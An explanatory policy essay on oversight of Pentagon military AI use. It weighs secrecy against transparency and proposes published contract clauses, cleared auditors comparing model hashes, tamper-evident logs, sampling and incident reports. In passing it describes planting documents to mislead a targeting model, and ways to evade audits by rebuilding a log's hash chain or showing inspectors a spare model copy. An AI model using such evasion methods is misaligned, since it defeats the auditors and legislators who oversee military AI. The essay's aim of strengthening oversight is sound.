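An inspector general can examine only the records that someone has kept. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, parts of the department had stopped funding the data platform for tracking and reducing civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on it. Without good data on who died, an auditor would struggle to tell which of an AI agent's recommendations had been wrong.

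### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An enemy that knew which model the US used could test attacks on a copy, for instance by finding which planted documents made it overlook a launcher. A single query may expose a source, because anyone who reads a question about a phone call learns that someone intercepted it. Companies want to keep prices and methods from their competitors, and might tell the Pentagon less about their models' faults if rivals could read the reports.

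A published limit can also help an enemy. If a contract required drones to turn back whenever they lost contact with their operators, an enemy who read the contract would know that jamming would stop an attack.

Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made this point to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. A list of model updates, a budget line and a job advertisement might together reveal a planned operation.

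But the Pentagon also classifies information that needs no protection. In an October memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for release delays that damage public trust. An Air Force notice described frequent over-classification. Wallin thought much of the information the Pentagon handles is not sensitive enough for a classification mistake to matter greatly. Feinberg's remedy is to test AI tools that help classify documents. These tools might correct mistakes faster or make new ones on a larger scale.

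The Pentagon also withholds records of unclassified work. The Air Force paid the company Ask Sage $109,490 for a project on generative AI and answered a FOIA request about it with many fully redacted pages, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. Trade secrets might justify some of those redactions, but they hardly explain withholding the project's purpose. Jack Shanahan was more open when he led an earlier Pentagon AI office. He told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing with reporters, leaving out anything sensitive, because he felt he owed the public an account of it.

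A reasonable test is whether publishing a fact would let an enemy do something it couldn't do already. By that test, much of what Warren asked for could be public:

| Information | What an enemy could gain | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General limits on use, such as the "any lawful use" clause | very little, since OpenAI has published similar text | publish |
| Whether the supplier can see or block requests | little from a yes or no, but more from details of the filters | publish the answer and classify the method |
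| Dates and broad purposes of amendments | possibly a hint of a new operation | publish, with a delay for sensitive missions |
| Exact model version and settings | a better copy on which to rehearse attacks | give to auditors and committees at once |
| Test methods and overall results | little, unless they expose a specific weakness | publish a summary and classify the weaknesses |
| Share of recommendations rejected and time spent on reviews | some insight into the pace of a current campaign | publish after the campaign |
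| Targets, queries and intelligence sources | a great deal | keep secret |

Limits that an enemy could exploit, such as the rule about a drone that loses contact, would need more protection than the general clauses in the first row. The model version is the hardest case, because outsiders need it to know whether public test results apply, but it would also help attackers. Naming only the model family would be a compromise, and the Pentagon has already disclosed part of this information by naming its suppliers.

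The disputed definition of OpenAI's Mission Models would easily pass the test. An enemy might infer that a model with few refusals is also more likely to obey planted instructions, but the enemy would try that attack anyway.

### Checks that keep secrets

Publishing more would not be enough on its own. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes AI systems whose reasoning people can't fully follow, used inside national security agencies whose work the public can't see. A security clearance lets an inspector see the agency's work, but the inspector may read every query in the launcher hunt and still not know why the model ranked one vehicle above another. Inspectors therefore need evidence of how the model performs as well as access to documents.

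The Pentagon could disclose a contract's terms through **published standard clauses**. Ordinary federal contracts rely heavily on standard clauses that anyone can look up, but the Pentagon made its July 2025 AI agreements under more flexible rules. An analysis of Hegseth's January strategy on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, described the planned "any lawful use" language as "not yet publicly released". The Pentagon could instead publish a short menu of clauses and announce which ones each supplier had accepted. One clause might require a person to approve each engagement, another might let the supplier block listed uses, and a third might allow every lawful use and give the supplier no power to block any.

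A public menu of contract terms would let people compare suppliers without reading a classified contract, and would show whether the eight deals were the same, as Warren asked. It would have to be updated whenever a contract was amended, or it would soon mislead people. It would also need published definitions, because words such as "intentionally" can decide how much a clause allows. The menu would show only what the parties had promised, even if it were complete and accurate.

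**Cleared auditors** could check the rest of the contract and the model itself. They might come from the inspector general's office or the Government Accountability Office, as long as neither the supplier nor the command using the model chose them. To confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, they could compare the two files' cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the model would almost certainly change the code. If the hashes matched, the auditors would know that the files were the same without having to study the supplier's secrets.

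The hash would also have to cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, since changes to any of these can alter its behaviour. Auditors would need to confirm that the copy they checked was the one answering queries, not a spare kept for inspections. A match would not show whether the original tests were any good.

**Tamper-evident logs** could cover operational use. For each target, the system would record the model version, the data it used, what the officer saw, how long the review took and who approved the strike. Each entry would include a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain. An operator with full control of the system could hide the change by rebuilding the chain, so the system would send its latest hash to the inspector general every hour. The inspector general would learn nothing about the targets from the hash, but could use it to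 detect any later change to the entries it covered.

Such a log can't prove that the software recorded everything. It could still have shown whether Claude contributed to nominating the school in Minab, if the system recorded which model did each step.

Auditors could find careless habits by checking a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. If officers spent under 20 seconds on 5 percent of their approvals, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such approval more than 99 percent of the time. But sampling is a poor way to find a rare violation, however serious. If only one approval in 10,000 broke a rule, a sample of 100 would have a 1 percent chance of including it.

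**Incident reports** are better suited to rare failures, because the people who notice a failure can report it. The repository in the Senate's defence bill would collect such reports from inside the Pentagon. Contracts could also give a supplier's cleared engineers an explicit right to report failures directly to the inspector general, so they wouldn't have to go through a manager without a clearance. Reports would still miss errors that nobody recognised at the time, such as an out-of-date record that everyone trusted, so auditors would also have to reinvestigate some strikes that seemed to have gone well.

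**Classified reports to Congress** would give the findings to people who can change the law or the budget. The Pentagon must already notify the defence committees when it waives a weapons review, but those notices cover only a small part of the findings. A fuller report would list every amendment and model version, the share of recommendations officers rejected, the errors auditors found and any inquiry the secretary blocked.

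Members of Congress who read the report couldn't tell voters what they had learned, and might not be able to show it to an outside engineer who could explain it. They could also fail to follow up, as the committees did with Hegseth's incomplete letters about Anthropic. Congress could guard against these problems by specifying in law what the report must contain, requiring an unclassified summary, and withholding part of the Pentagon's AI budget until it received both documents.
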